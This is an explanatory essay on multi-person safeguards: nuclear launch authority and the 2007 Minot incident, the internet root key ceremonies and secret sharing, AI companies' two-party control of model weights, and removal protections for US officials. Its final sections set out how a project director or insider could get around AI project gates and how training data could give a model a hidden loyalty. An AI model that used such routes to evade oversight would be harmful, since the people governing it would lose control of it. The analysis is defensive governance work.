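Under the two-person rule in the U.S. Air Force's 2020 nuclear safety instruction, each member of a pair must be certified as reliable, have completed safety training, be assigned to the task and know its safety requirements. Each must also be able to promptly detect a mistake or an unauthorized step, so a guard who does not understand a missile's wiring cannot be the second person for a technician working on it.

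The rule applies inside "no-lone zones", which the Air Force marks at inner entry points but never on the outside, where a sign would reveal what the building held. A violation occurs when one person had the chance to tamper with a weapon, even without touching anything. Anyone who sees a wrong step must act at once to stop it. Unqualified visitors need two qualified escorts. Two people with only interim certificates cannot form a pair, and the guard at the entrance cannot pair with someone inside.

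The Pentagon also screens the people it certifies. The criteria in its manual include dependability, technical skill, emotional stability, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty" (ClearanceJobs, 2025). The last criterion helps to ensure that crews will carry out a valid order, but it probably also makes them less likely to question one.

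### From the order to the launch

Blair (2018), a former missile launch officer, describes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* how a launch order would reach the crews. A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a satchel of war plans. The president would normally confer with advisers over a secure line, while the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explained the options. Once the president chose one, staff in the Pentagon's war room, where the ranking officer on duty is normally a colonel, would ask for a code from a card known as the "biscuit". If the code matched, they would send the launch order straight to the crews.

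The launch order, which is shorter than a tweet, gives the war plan, the starting time, a code to unlock the weapons, and a code to prove that the order is genuine. In an underground launch center, two officers compare the authentication code with one sealed in their safe. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require both officers to authenticate the order before they enable or launch a missile. One officer may sleep during a quiet shift, but both must be awake whenever the container of authentication codes is unlocked.

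To launch, the officers turn two keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both in time, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. Blair estimates that a crew could finish its checklist in just over a minute. As many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order.

The crew's command counts as only one vote. A matching command from a second launch center allows the missile to launch without further delay. If only one center votes, a timer holds the missile for at least 30 minutes so that another center can notice and cancel the command. Any crew that sees signs of an unauthorized command must start canceling it immediately. If nobody cancels in time, the missile would still launch, presumably so that one surviving center could retaliate after an attack.

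The Air Force normally requires at least two centers to be able to monitor and block each missile. If only one can, its crew must generally erase the launch codes there, or a team must manually lock the missiles in a safe position. Two officers conspiring to start a war would therefore have to get past crews at other sites. They would also need the unlock code, which they do not have.

Permissive action links, the coded locks that followed the Joint Committee's inspection of bases in Europe, keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. According to Blair, locking devices reached the bombers in 1970, the silo missiles in 1977 and the submarines in 1997. High-level military command centers hold the codes. The president does not have them, because the card proves only the president's identity.

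*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais 2019) distinguishes the legal authority to use nuclear weapons from the physical ability to use them. The two-person rule divides that ability among several people so that they will probably act only when someone with authority tells them to. Coded locks move part of the ability from the crews to the command centers. Some risk remains at the centers, because launch crews assume that an order with matching codes came from the president. The locks also provide less protection once a war has begun. According to an article in War on the Rocks, after a limited strike the military would already have the unlock codes for selected further strikes and would not need the president to authenticate again.

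### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

In August 2007 the Air Force was removing nuclear warheads from cruise missiles at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota and flying the missiles to Barksdale in Louisiana. Each B-52 bomber carried twelve, six on a pylon under each wing. Before the flight of 30 August, staff at Minot swapped one of the scheduled pylons for another whose parts were closer to expiring. They changed the movement plan but not the documents crews used for their daily work. The crews collected the original pylon, which nobody had prepared, so its six missiles still contained nuclear warheads.

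Four groups should have discovered the mistake. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) found that the crew that opened the storage building did not properly check the missiles. The convoy crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew should each have checked them again, but none followed the procedure. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the officer who made the last check looked only at the pylon with the harmless missiles. The bomber flew to Barksdale, Louisiana, and stood on the ramp for nine hours before a convoy crew came to unload it, followed the procedure and found the warheads.

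The board, which advises the defense secretary, found that the crews' routine had been slipping for years. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before any other work began, but convoy crews had started hitching the trailer during it to save time. Crews had once marked harmless missiles with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 Minot used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed form with serial numbers each time bomber weapons passed from one crew to the next, though it still required one for the warheads of land-based missiles. Some crew members did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload meant they had to look at it.

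Nobody above wing level had adequately reviewed these changes, and inspectors had missed them. An inspection might require a unit to prepare only one aircraft. General Larry Welch, who led the inquiry, told the Senate that inspections had become too limited to demonstrate readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

Four checks offer great protection only if they fail independently. If each missed one error in a hundred for unrelated reasons, all four would miss the same error once in a hundred million times. At Minot the crews probably shared the belief that no nuclear weapons were involved, and each could assume that the crew before it had looked. One wrong belief was enough to defeat all four checks. A signed form would have helped because each crew would have had to read the serial numbers. The board recommended bringing the form back.

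Nobody at Minot was trying to steal or use a weapon, but a thief who worked there could have exploited the same habits. Pairing people would not have helped much if both people had stopped looking.

### A decision for one person

These safeguards are meant to prevent anyone from using a weapon without a valid order, but they do not test whether the order is wise. The president has sole authority to order a nuclear attack, and military advisers must transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The president needs no agreement from those advisers or from Congress. No statute limits this authority, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* points out.

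The president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons began as a restraint on generals. After the bombing of Nagasaki, the military planned to use a third bomb on 19 August 1945. According to *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), President Truman learned of the plan and told commanders not to use another bomb without his explicit approval. *All the King's Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the policy paper NSC-30 confirmed the president's authority in 1948 and that the Pentagon did so again in 2024.

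The need for speed later became a second reason for sole authority. A missile can cross the world in 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive in 15. Blair writes that in some situations the briefing might last 30 seconds and the president might have six minutes or less to decide. In 1979 President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call in the middle of the night reporting 220 Soviet missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was preparing to wake Carter when he learned in a further call that it was a false alarm caused by a failed computer chip.

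The president is expected to consult advisers first, but this is only a custom. In exercises and real incidents over the decade before Blair wrote, emergency calls often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

Some officers say they would refuse an illegal order. In November 2017 a Senate committee asked General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, what would happen if a president ignored legal advice against a strike. Kehler said he would tell the president that he had a question and was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know. An article in Inkstick is more hopeful, calling it inconceivable that commanders would treat a sudden order as routine if the president had consulted nobody. Lewis and Tertrais mention a submarine captain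 who said he would insist on confirmation and a justification if ordered to launch in peacetime.

Blair doubts that this protects much. Senior commanders would receive the order at the same moment as the crews, and a message canceling it would almost certainly arrive too late. The generals had also spoken only of illegal orders, and said little about what would make an order illegal. Refusal is most likely when an order comes without warning and less likely during a crisis, when the order would seem plausible and a frightened or badly informed president might be most tempted to give it.

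In 1974, during the Watergate scandal, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger reportedly told the Pentagon to check with them before carrying out any strange order from President Nixon. Blair calls this instruction possibly prudent but legally dubious. Neither secretary had the power to veto a launch, so an officer who waited for their approval would have been disobeying the commander-in-chief. Nixon could also have dismissed both secretaries. The instruction had not been tested when he resigned that August.

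Something similar happened after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, when the Speaker of the House and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff discussed the president's control of nuclear weapons. Just Security (2022) described these conversations as part of a nuclear command crisis. In both cases officials improvised because no rule gave them a role in the launch decision.

Schlesinger later studied the opposite problem. After the Minot flight and another embarrassing incident, the Pentagon chose him to lead a task force on how it managed its nuclear weapons, according to World Politics Review's *Global Insights*.

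### Proposals for a second signature

Most reform proposals concern first use, meaning a nuclear attack that is not a response to another nuclear attack. A 2017 bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would forbid first use unless Congress had declared war and specifically authorized the use of nuclear weapons. The president could still order retaliation alone against a confirmed nuclear attack. Markey and Lieu argue that a nuclear first strike would start a war, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war.

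*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposes a check that would keep the decision inside the executive branch. Before any first use, the defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could name a deputy. The requirement would not apply during an enemy attack. Betts and Waxman think the rule would also guard against false orders sent by hackers or a deranged aide. It would give officers a legal basis to refuse an order that lacked the certificates, so they would not have to choose between obedience and mutiny.

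Lewis and Tertrais propose a more limited change, in which Congress would require the president, when time allowed, to consult the vice president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, without giving any of them a veto.

The usual objection to all such rules is that they would slow the president down. This objection is weak against a rule that exempts retaliation, but stronger when an enemy is clearly about to launch. Blair thinks the Markey–Lieu bill might keep the president from acting in time if North Korea were preparing an attack, because Congress could take too long to vote. He also warns that once Congress had authorized first use, the president could still make a terrible decision alone as the crisis changed. Two officials could respond much faster than Congress, although the missed emergency calls suggest that even they might be hard to reach.

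Others worry that limiting the president's authority would weaken deterrence. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, credits the existing system with helping to deter nuclear war for more than seventy years. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that allies without nuclear weapons also want the United States to keep the option of using its own on their behalf. Their preference is an argument against banning first use, but it does not show that an enemy would be less afraid of a president who needed two signatures. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries take a threat less seriously when a country decides collectively.

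The constitutional objection is harder to settle. The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, and Blair considers it debatable whether Congress can dictate the chain of command below the president. Supporters of reform answer that the Constitution also lets Congress make rules for the armed forces, and that certifying an order helps ensure that officers carry out the president's real and lawful commands. Betts and Waxman prefer that the executive branch adopt the procedure itself. That would avoid much of the dispute, but a later president could revoke the procedure.

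Another weakness of their proposal is that the president can dismiss both the defense secretary and the attorney general, and could look for deputies who would sign. The search would take time and attract attention, which might be enough to stop an impulsive order. The proposal would do less to stop a president who had planned ahead and chosen loyal officials for both posts.

None of this has become law. Dumbacher reports that the bills on first use have had few supporters in Congress and seem unlikely to advance, although 61 percent of Americans in a recent poll were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

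### Russia and Pakistan

Lewis and Tertrais compared the nine nuclear-armed states and found that countries with powerful presidents tend to treat a launch as one person's decision. They put Russia and France closest to the American model, which for Russia is a change from Soviet procedure. Russia still needs many people to carry out a launch order. Even Perimetr, its partly automated retaliation system, works only after someone switches it on, and it keeps a person involved in the decision.

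Pakistan gives the decision to a committee. General Pervez Musharraf, who had seized power the year before, set up the National Command Authority in February 2000 and chaired it himself. An ordinance he issued in 2007 put the prime minister and senior ministers on it, according to the Stimson Center. The prime minister later became its chair. In May 2025, during fighting with India, the military announced that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the authority, according to Reuters' *Pakistan PM calls meeting of body that oversees nuclear arsenal* (2025).

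The committee may never have controlled the generals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *National Command Authority (NCA)* cites the International Institute for Strategic Studies' judgment that the military would probably prevail in practice. A military secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, handles nuclear matters on the prime minister's behalf.

A constitutional amendment in 2025 then strengthened the army chief, Asim Munir. It created the post of chief of defense forces, which went to him. According to StratNews Global, the prime minister appoints the head of a new National Strategic Command from among serving generals, on Munir's recommendation. The Wire, an Indian outlet critical of the change, claims that a nuclear launch now depends on Munir's judgment alone. An Asia Times article counters that the prime minister still chairs the authority and that nothing fundamental has changed.

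Asia Times is right about the formal rule, since the committee keeps the final decision. But a committee's vote matters less when one member recommends the commander who will carry it out. In the American system, one person decides whether to launch, though many people are needed to carry out the order. Pakistan formally gives the decision to a group but has put the forces that would carry it out more firmly under one officer's control.

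### Two engineers and one director

An AI project could apply the two-person rule to dangerous actions such as copying the model weights. Two engineers might have to approve any copy, and staff at another site might have 30 minutes to cancel it. This would make it much harder for a thief or a rogue employee to take the model, but it would not stop a director or a president who had the authority to order the copy. The engineers, like the officers in a launch center, would check that the order was genuine and then carry it out.

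The second engineer would also have to recognize a forbidden act. A launch crew can see that a command has arrived without a valid order, but an engineer reviewing a change to a model's training might not see that it would create a hidden loyalty. If the project gave the review to an AI system trained on the same data, that system might share the model's fault, and the two checks would fail together, as the four did at Minot.

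Human crews might refuse a launch order. American policy reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans, and Dumbacher, who worked on the commitment in government, notes that President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this in 2024. But the commitment does not guarantee that humans will carry out the decision, so a president could keep it and still replace the people who might refuse with automated systems.

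To restrain its leader, a project would need to require a second signature on the order itself. The best argument against requiring one for a nuclear launch is that an incoming missile may be only minutes away. A large training run takes weeks or months, so its managers can usually wait a day for another official to agree. They might not be able to wait if they needed a model to stop a cyberattack already under way. An exception for attacks, like the one Betts and Waxman propose, would solve that problem, but the leader should not be the only person who decides when an attack has begun.

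## Splitting a key among several people: the internet's root key and AI model weights

A rule that requires a second signature restrains a leader only if the act cannot go ahead without that signature. Cryptography can enforce such a rule by locking data or equipment with a key that no single person holds. Engineers call this multi-party authorization, or a k-of-n rule if any k of the n key holders can unlock it together. The organizations that run the internet's naming system have protected their most important key this way since 2010, mostly in public.

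### The root key and its holders

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, the file at the top of this system, lists the servers responsible for .com, .org and every other ending. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered this information on the way, and every chain of signatures leads back to the root key. Someone who secretly used that key could sign a forged root zone, and computers that check signatures would accept it.

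IANA, an arm of the nonprofit ICANN, keeps the root key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites: El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if someone tampers with them, as a key holder explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). About four times a year, IANA holds a ceremony at one of the sites, where it uses the root key to sign a set of working keys. Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, then uses those working keys to sign the root zone file for the next three months.

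Fourteen outside volunteers, seven for each site, serve as "crypto officers". IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists their names and countries. The countries currently include Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka, Iceland and the Philippines. Nobody affiliated with ICANN or Verisign may serve. Seven more volunteers hold what IANA would need to restore the key from a backup.

Each officer keeps a metal key to a safe deposit box at the site. The box contains a smart card in a tamper-evident bag, and the device cannot use the root key until someone inserts three of the seven officers' cards. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) gives the PIN for every card as 11223344, so the protection comes from the locks and the number of people needed to open them.

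The officers cannot reach their boxes alone. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness must enter the safe room together, and two more employees open the two safes, one for the cards and one for the devices. Including the three officers, that makes seven people. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* sets the minimum attendance at about 13, because it adds stand-ins, technical staff, an outside auditor and a representative of Verisign. IANA also tries to bring a fourth officer in case one of the three has a problem.

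The administrator follows a written script, and the witness records every departure from it. Cameras film the rooms, and IANA streams the ceremony live. Under IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), an accounting firm independent of ICANN and Verisign audits the whole operation every year, and IANA publishes the result.

### The ceremonies of 2020

IANA held ceremonies for ten years without a delay. On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, a safe at El Segundo would not open. A locksmith spent 20 hours drilling out the lock while staff took turns guarding the site, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020).

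The next ceremony was due on 23 April, when the pandemic had stopped most international travel. The existing signatures would run out in July, and ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) warned of widespread failures across the internet if nobody renewed them. The minutes rank four plans. ICANN's first choice was a normal ceremony, and its second was one with only American officers, of whom Culpeper had exactly three. The third was a ceremony in California with no outside officer in the room, and the last was to stop signing the root zone.

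In March, IANA's head, Kim Davies, told a mailing list of network operators that staff could get the officers' cards by borrowing their metal keys or drilling open their boxes. Sergey Myasoedov replied that using the cards without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the system. An internal ICANN committee revised the rules on 6 April, and the board approved the plans ten days later.

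Four officers sealed their keys in tamper-evident bags and sent them to ICANN employees near Los Angeles. Only seven people were in the building for the ceremony, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. The officers took part by video and could interrupt with questions or objections. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of three so they would not need another ceremony that year. In December, Pavez (2020), who managed the keys for IANA, announced that the next ceremony would also have seven local staff and no outside officers in the room.

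The emergency was real, and IANA handled it openly. But the episode also showed how much the officers' power depended on ICANN's restraint. ICANN had designed the sites so that staff could hold a ceremony alone in a disaster. Staff could have drilled open the box of any officer who refused to send a key, and ICANN's own committee could change the rules. The officers could still watch and complain, and the auditor could report what had happened. The arrangement protects well against a thief or a rogue employee, but it relies mainly on publicity to protect against ICANN itself.

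The US government could also interfere. Both sites are in the United States, and the key holder writing for APNIC points out that the authorities there could keep foreign officers out. A site abroad would reduce that risk. But Davies argues in Kühne's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that every extra site is another place to defend, and that each site would be unused for longer, giving an intruder more time to tamper with it.

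### How to split a secret

IANA encrypts its backups of the root key and divides the encryption key among the seven recovery volunteers, so that any five of them can rebuild it. Under IANA's policy, no person or organization may ever hold the complete encryption key. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method for dividing a secret this way.

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number from 0 to 10, in this case 3, and uses it as the slope of a line that starts at the secret:

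f(x) = 7 + 3x

The first person receives the value at x = 1, which is 10. At x = 2 the line reaches 13, which leaves a remainder of 2, and at x = 3 it reaches 16, which leaves 5. The three shares are therefore 10, 2 and 5.

Two points determine a line, so any two people can work back to the secret at x = 0. The second and third people see the value rise from 2 to 5 in one step, so the slope is 3. Going back two steps from 2 gives −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The first and second people see a change of −8, which is also 3 modulo 11, and going back one step from 10 gives 7. The first and third people see a change of −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so they also get a slope of 3 and a secret of 7.

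One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The first person knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 10, a secret of 1 would require a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possibilities. Since every slope was equally likely, every secret remains equally likely.

To require k people instead of two, the scheme uses a curve with k − 1 random coefficients, which takes k points to determine. Real systems use a very large prime number instead of 11. The scheme's weakness is that the machine that creates the shares and the machine that later combines them each hold the whole secret.

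### How much protection a k-of-n rule gives

Suppose that each of n holders is corrupt with probability p, meaning willing to help someone misuse the key, and that one holder's corruption has no bearing on another's. The probability that at least k of them are corrupt, which is enough for capture, is

P(capture) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n.

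A high k makes capture unlikely but also makes the key harder to use when people are ill or traveling. The table is based on five holders, each with a 10 percent chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10 percent chance of being absent.

| Approvals required | Chance that enough holders are corrupt | Chance that too few are present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.081 | 0.0005 |
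| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0005 | 0.081 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

A 5-of-5 rule is almost impossible to corrupt, but absences would block it 41 percent of the time. People who rely on a key that fails so often will soon want a way around it, and the emergency procedure may then become the easiest way to capture the key. A 3-of-5 rule is a reasonable compromise on these numbers.

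These figures assume that the holders are independent, so the power to dismiss them can matter far more than their number. If one official can replace all five, that official can succeed even when none of the original holders is corrupt. The risk is then at least the 0.1 chance that the official is corrupt, which is ten thousand times the figure for a 5-of-5 rule.

The root key's figures have the same weakness. IANA puts the chance of finding a group able to misuse the key at less than one in a million if 5 percent of trusted people are dishonest. The formula gives a chance of about one in 266 that at least three of the seven outside officers are dishonest. The rest of the protection comes from the administrator, the witness and the people who open the safes, all of whom are staff. If their employer ordered them to cooperate, the chance of finding such a group would rise to about one in 266.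 In 2020 the employer also had the officers' keys.

### Two-party control at an AI company

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard, ASL-3, with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* lists more than 100 controls, including two-party authorization for access to model weights. According to a longer report Anthropic published that month, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

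Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the company could notice and block the transfer. Anthropic called this control preliminary.

These measures make it harder for an outsider to steal the weights through one hijacked account, but they offer less protection against insiders. The standard excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defined as people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Two such employees could approve each other's requests, and a manager could put pressure on both. Anthropic also excluded insiders working for a state, and said it still had to reduce the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

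Cloud companies are another difficulty because they own many of the machines that run models. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage, and the critical post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that this must include spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Requiring a second signature inside Anthropic would not stop someone who could read the weights directly from a cloud company's hardware.

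By 2026 Anthropic was taking insider threats more seriously. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's revised policy recommends that the industry protect weights against insiders up to and including the chief executive. That is the right standard for preventing capture, but a recommendation doesn't commit anyone to meeting it. Two-party control could meet that standard only if the chief executive had no power over the second party.

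### Gates for a state-run project

A government could require several signatures for the most dangerous acts in its AI project, most obviously copying the model weights. The project could store the weights encrypted and split the decryption key among five holders from different institutions. A director who ordered a technician to hand over the disks would then get unreadable data.

Splitting the key protects the weights less once the project uses the model. The root key is only 256 bytes long, so a sealed device can do all the necessary calculations without releasing it. A frontier model's weights can fill terabytes and may run around the clock on thousands of chips, which have to decrypt the weights to use them. Whoever administers those machines may be able to copy the weights without asking the key holders. Some chips can keep data encrypted until it is inside the processor. They would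 make copying harder, but the project would then have to trust whoever controls the chips' keys and software.

For training runs, the software that assigns chips to jobs could reject any large job that lacked three signatures. A director might get around this by dividing a run into smaller jobs or by using a data center outside the system. Inspectors would therefore need to count the project's chips and measure its electricity use themselves.

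Key holders could also approve changes to a model's instructions by signing the exact text. The machines running the model would reject any version without valid signatures. This should work well for written instructions, which a holder can read in an afternoon, but it would work badly for training data because nobody can read all of it. Holders might unknowingly approve data that gives the model a hidden loyalty.

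Unrestricted access to a model should be the hardest permission to get, including for the head of the project. The key holders could grant it to a named person for one task and a few hours. But a person who used that time to produce hacking tools would still have them after the permission expired.

Stopping an action should take fewer signatures than starting one. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three holders can block an action by refusing to sign. If halting a training run or withdrawing someone's access also took three signatures, three corrupt holders could keep a dangerous model running. One holder should be able to stop it, much as a single missile crew can cancel another crew's launch command.

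All these gates depend on equipment inside a building, and whoever controls the building could replace the computer that checks signatures with one that accepts anything. Replacing the device that holds the internet's root key would achieve little, because computers around the world recognize signatures only from the real key. Encryption gives stored weights similar protection, since new hardware could not read them. But encryption does not protect a running model, which an official could take over by seizing the data center with the power on. The project could make this harder by having the key holders' own engineers install and inspect the checking equipment, and by using guards who do not work for the director.

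If someone stole the root key, IANA could replace it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020) calls for the ability to publish an interim key within 48 hours. Planned replacements are much slower. IANA created the current key in April 2024, according to its *Root KSK Ceremonies*, and began signing with it on 11 October 2026, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, Japan's domain registry. An AI project can also change its encryption keys, but that would not disable a copy of the weights that someone had already decrypted.

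## Independent boards and the president's power to dismiss them

A rule that three of five key holders must approve a dangerous act restrains a president only if the president cannot replace the holders. For about a century, American law limited the president's power to dismiss members of many government boards, with clauses like the one that protected the first atomic energy commissioners. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court removed most of that protection, though a separate ruling the same day let the Federal Reserve keep it.

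### How the law insulated a board

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had the usual design of an independent board. Congress created it in 1914 with five commissioners, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to the same party. They serve seven-year terms that end at different times, so a president would normally fill about three of the five seats in four years. The commissioners had for-cause protection, so the president could not dismiss them over a disagreement.

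The other features depend on that protection from dismissal. Without it, a president can end any member's term early and get around the party limit by firing everyone from the other party. Presidents could still influence the FTC through its budget and, later, by choosing its chair, whom the commissioners had at first elected themselves. But a president who disliked its decisions usually had to wait for a vacancy to change its membership.

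The Supreme Court approved this design in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner appointed by Roosevelt's predecessor, without giving a cause. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. Nine years earlier, in a case about a postmaster, the Court had ruled that presidents could dismiss executive officials at will. But it ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, reasoning that the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature or a court and involved no executive power. Congress went on to create dozens of similar boards.

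In 2010 the Court refused to extend the exception to officials shielded by two layers of for-cause protection within one agency. *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) then struck down for-cause protection for an agency with a single director. *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) did the same for the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, although that agency had narrower powers than the bureau. President Joe Biden replaced the director the same day. Boards with several members kept their protection for another five years.

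### The ruling against the FTC

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. Its Democratic chair resigned, as is customary, which left two members from each party. In March Trump fired the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of misconduct and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A district judge ordered Slaughter's return, but the Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered the case.

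In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with the president. Chief Justice John Roberts began with Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president and tells him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Because no president could do all that work alone, other officials use his power on his behalf. Roberts argued that if the president could not dismiss them, they could use that power against his wishes, and voters could not fairly hold him responsible for the result. Roberts also relied on the debates of 1789, when the First Congress set up the first departments. In his reading, Congress recognized then that the power to dismiss came from the Constitution, so no statute could limit it.

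The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues on behalf of the United States. The Court considered all of this executive work, so it overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on that decision for ninety years. Roberts replied that long use does not make a practice constitutional, and pointed to the nearly 300 legislative vetoes that Congress had enacted before the Court rejected them in 1983.

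Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution mentions only one way to remove officials, impeachment. Parliament had often restricted the English king's power to dismiss high officials, and she thought it unlikely that the founders, without saying so, gave a president more power than the king had. During the campaign to ratify the Constitution, Alexander Hamilton wrote that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officials. She read the debates of 1789 as settling only that the president could dismiss officials when Congress had set no limits.

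Other statements by Hamilton supported the majority, but the delegates who wrote the Constitution never discussed dismissal. The decision therefore rests heavily on six justices' view of what a single executive requires.

The president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of boards at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Sotomayor's list includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's job of regulating reactors. The agencies keep their powers, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, warned that presidents would now control powers that Congress might never have given them directly. Congress granted those powers by simple majorities, but would need two-thirds of each chamber to take them back over a president's veto.

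The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress can protect officials who have no executive power from dismissal, such as members of a body that only investigates and informs, or judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court. It also left open how its ruling affects officials below the top rank and ordinary civil servants. This could matter a great deal in an AI project, where the people in a position to refuse an order would include engineers and lawyers employed by the government. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule had already removed the usual protection against dismissal from tens of thousands more posts.

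### The case for dismissal and the case against it

If a board makes a disastrous decision and nobody can dismiss its members, an election changes little until their terms end. Roberts quoted Hamilton's warning that when several people share executive power, the public cannot tell whom to blame. He added that boards independent of the president are still political, because they come to depend on Congress instead. Humphrey was hardly a neutral expert. He had lost a race for the Senate, and Gorsuch suggests that his main qualification for the FTC was loyalty to the Republican Party.

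The president's power to dismiss also guards against capture by a subordinate. In Forethought's scenario about Project Prometheus, the director, not the president, captures the project. A law that protected the head of an AI project from dismissal would make such a plot easier.

The objection is that a president can use the same power to remove anyone who stands in the way. In 1935 the Supreme Court observed that officials cannot be expected to stay independent of someone who can dismiss them at will. Sotomayor wrote that for-cause protection kept presidents from using agencies to punish their enemies and reward their allies. Elections are also a poor remedy for the misuse of a secret program, because voters cannot punish a decision they never hear about, and a president in a final term will not face them again.

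Someone who runs a powerful project should be easy to dismiss, while someone who can only refuse consent or report a problem is much less dangerous and needs more protection from dismissal. But the ruling offers little support for treating them differently. Roberts approvingly quoted Hamilton's view that the executive loses its unity when the president is subject to the "control and co-operation" of counselors, which fairly describes a board with a veto.

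### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, sets interest rates and supervises banks. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so a president normally fills only two seats in four years. The law allows a president to dismiss governors only "for cause".

On 20 August 2025 the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose office had lost its protection from dismissal in *Collins*, published a letter accusing Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. He said that in 2021, before she joined the board, she had claimed two homes as her main residence. Less than half an hour later, Trump called on her to resign, and five days after that he announced that he had fired her. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history.

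In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook to stay in office while her lawsuit continued. The administration argued that only the president could judge what counted as cause, and that any concern about a governor's conduct or competence was enough. The Court held that judges can review the president's reasons and that cause must be substantial. Whether it is substantial enough depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how it relates to the governor's duties. The charge must show that the governor is unfit for the post, and must not be an excuse to install someone more agreeable. The Court did not decide whether the accusation against Cook met this standard.

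The court ruled for Cook because she had not had a fair chance to answer. Before dismissing a governor, the president must explain the evidence, provide a way to respond and set a deadline. An exchange of documents is enough, and the governor has no right to meet the president. Trump's social media post, which told Cook to resign and linked to a news article, did not meet these requirements. He could try to dismiss her again with proper notice.

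Cook's right to stay in office during the lawsuit may matter as much as the notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) contrasts her with Slaughter and two members of other boards, whom the Supreme Court kept out of office while their cases were pending. A court case can take more than a year, longer than most training runs.

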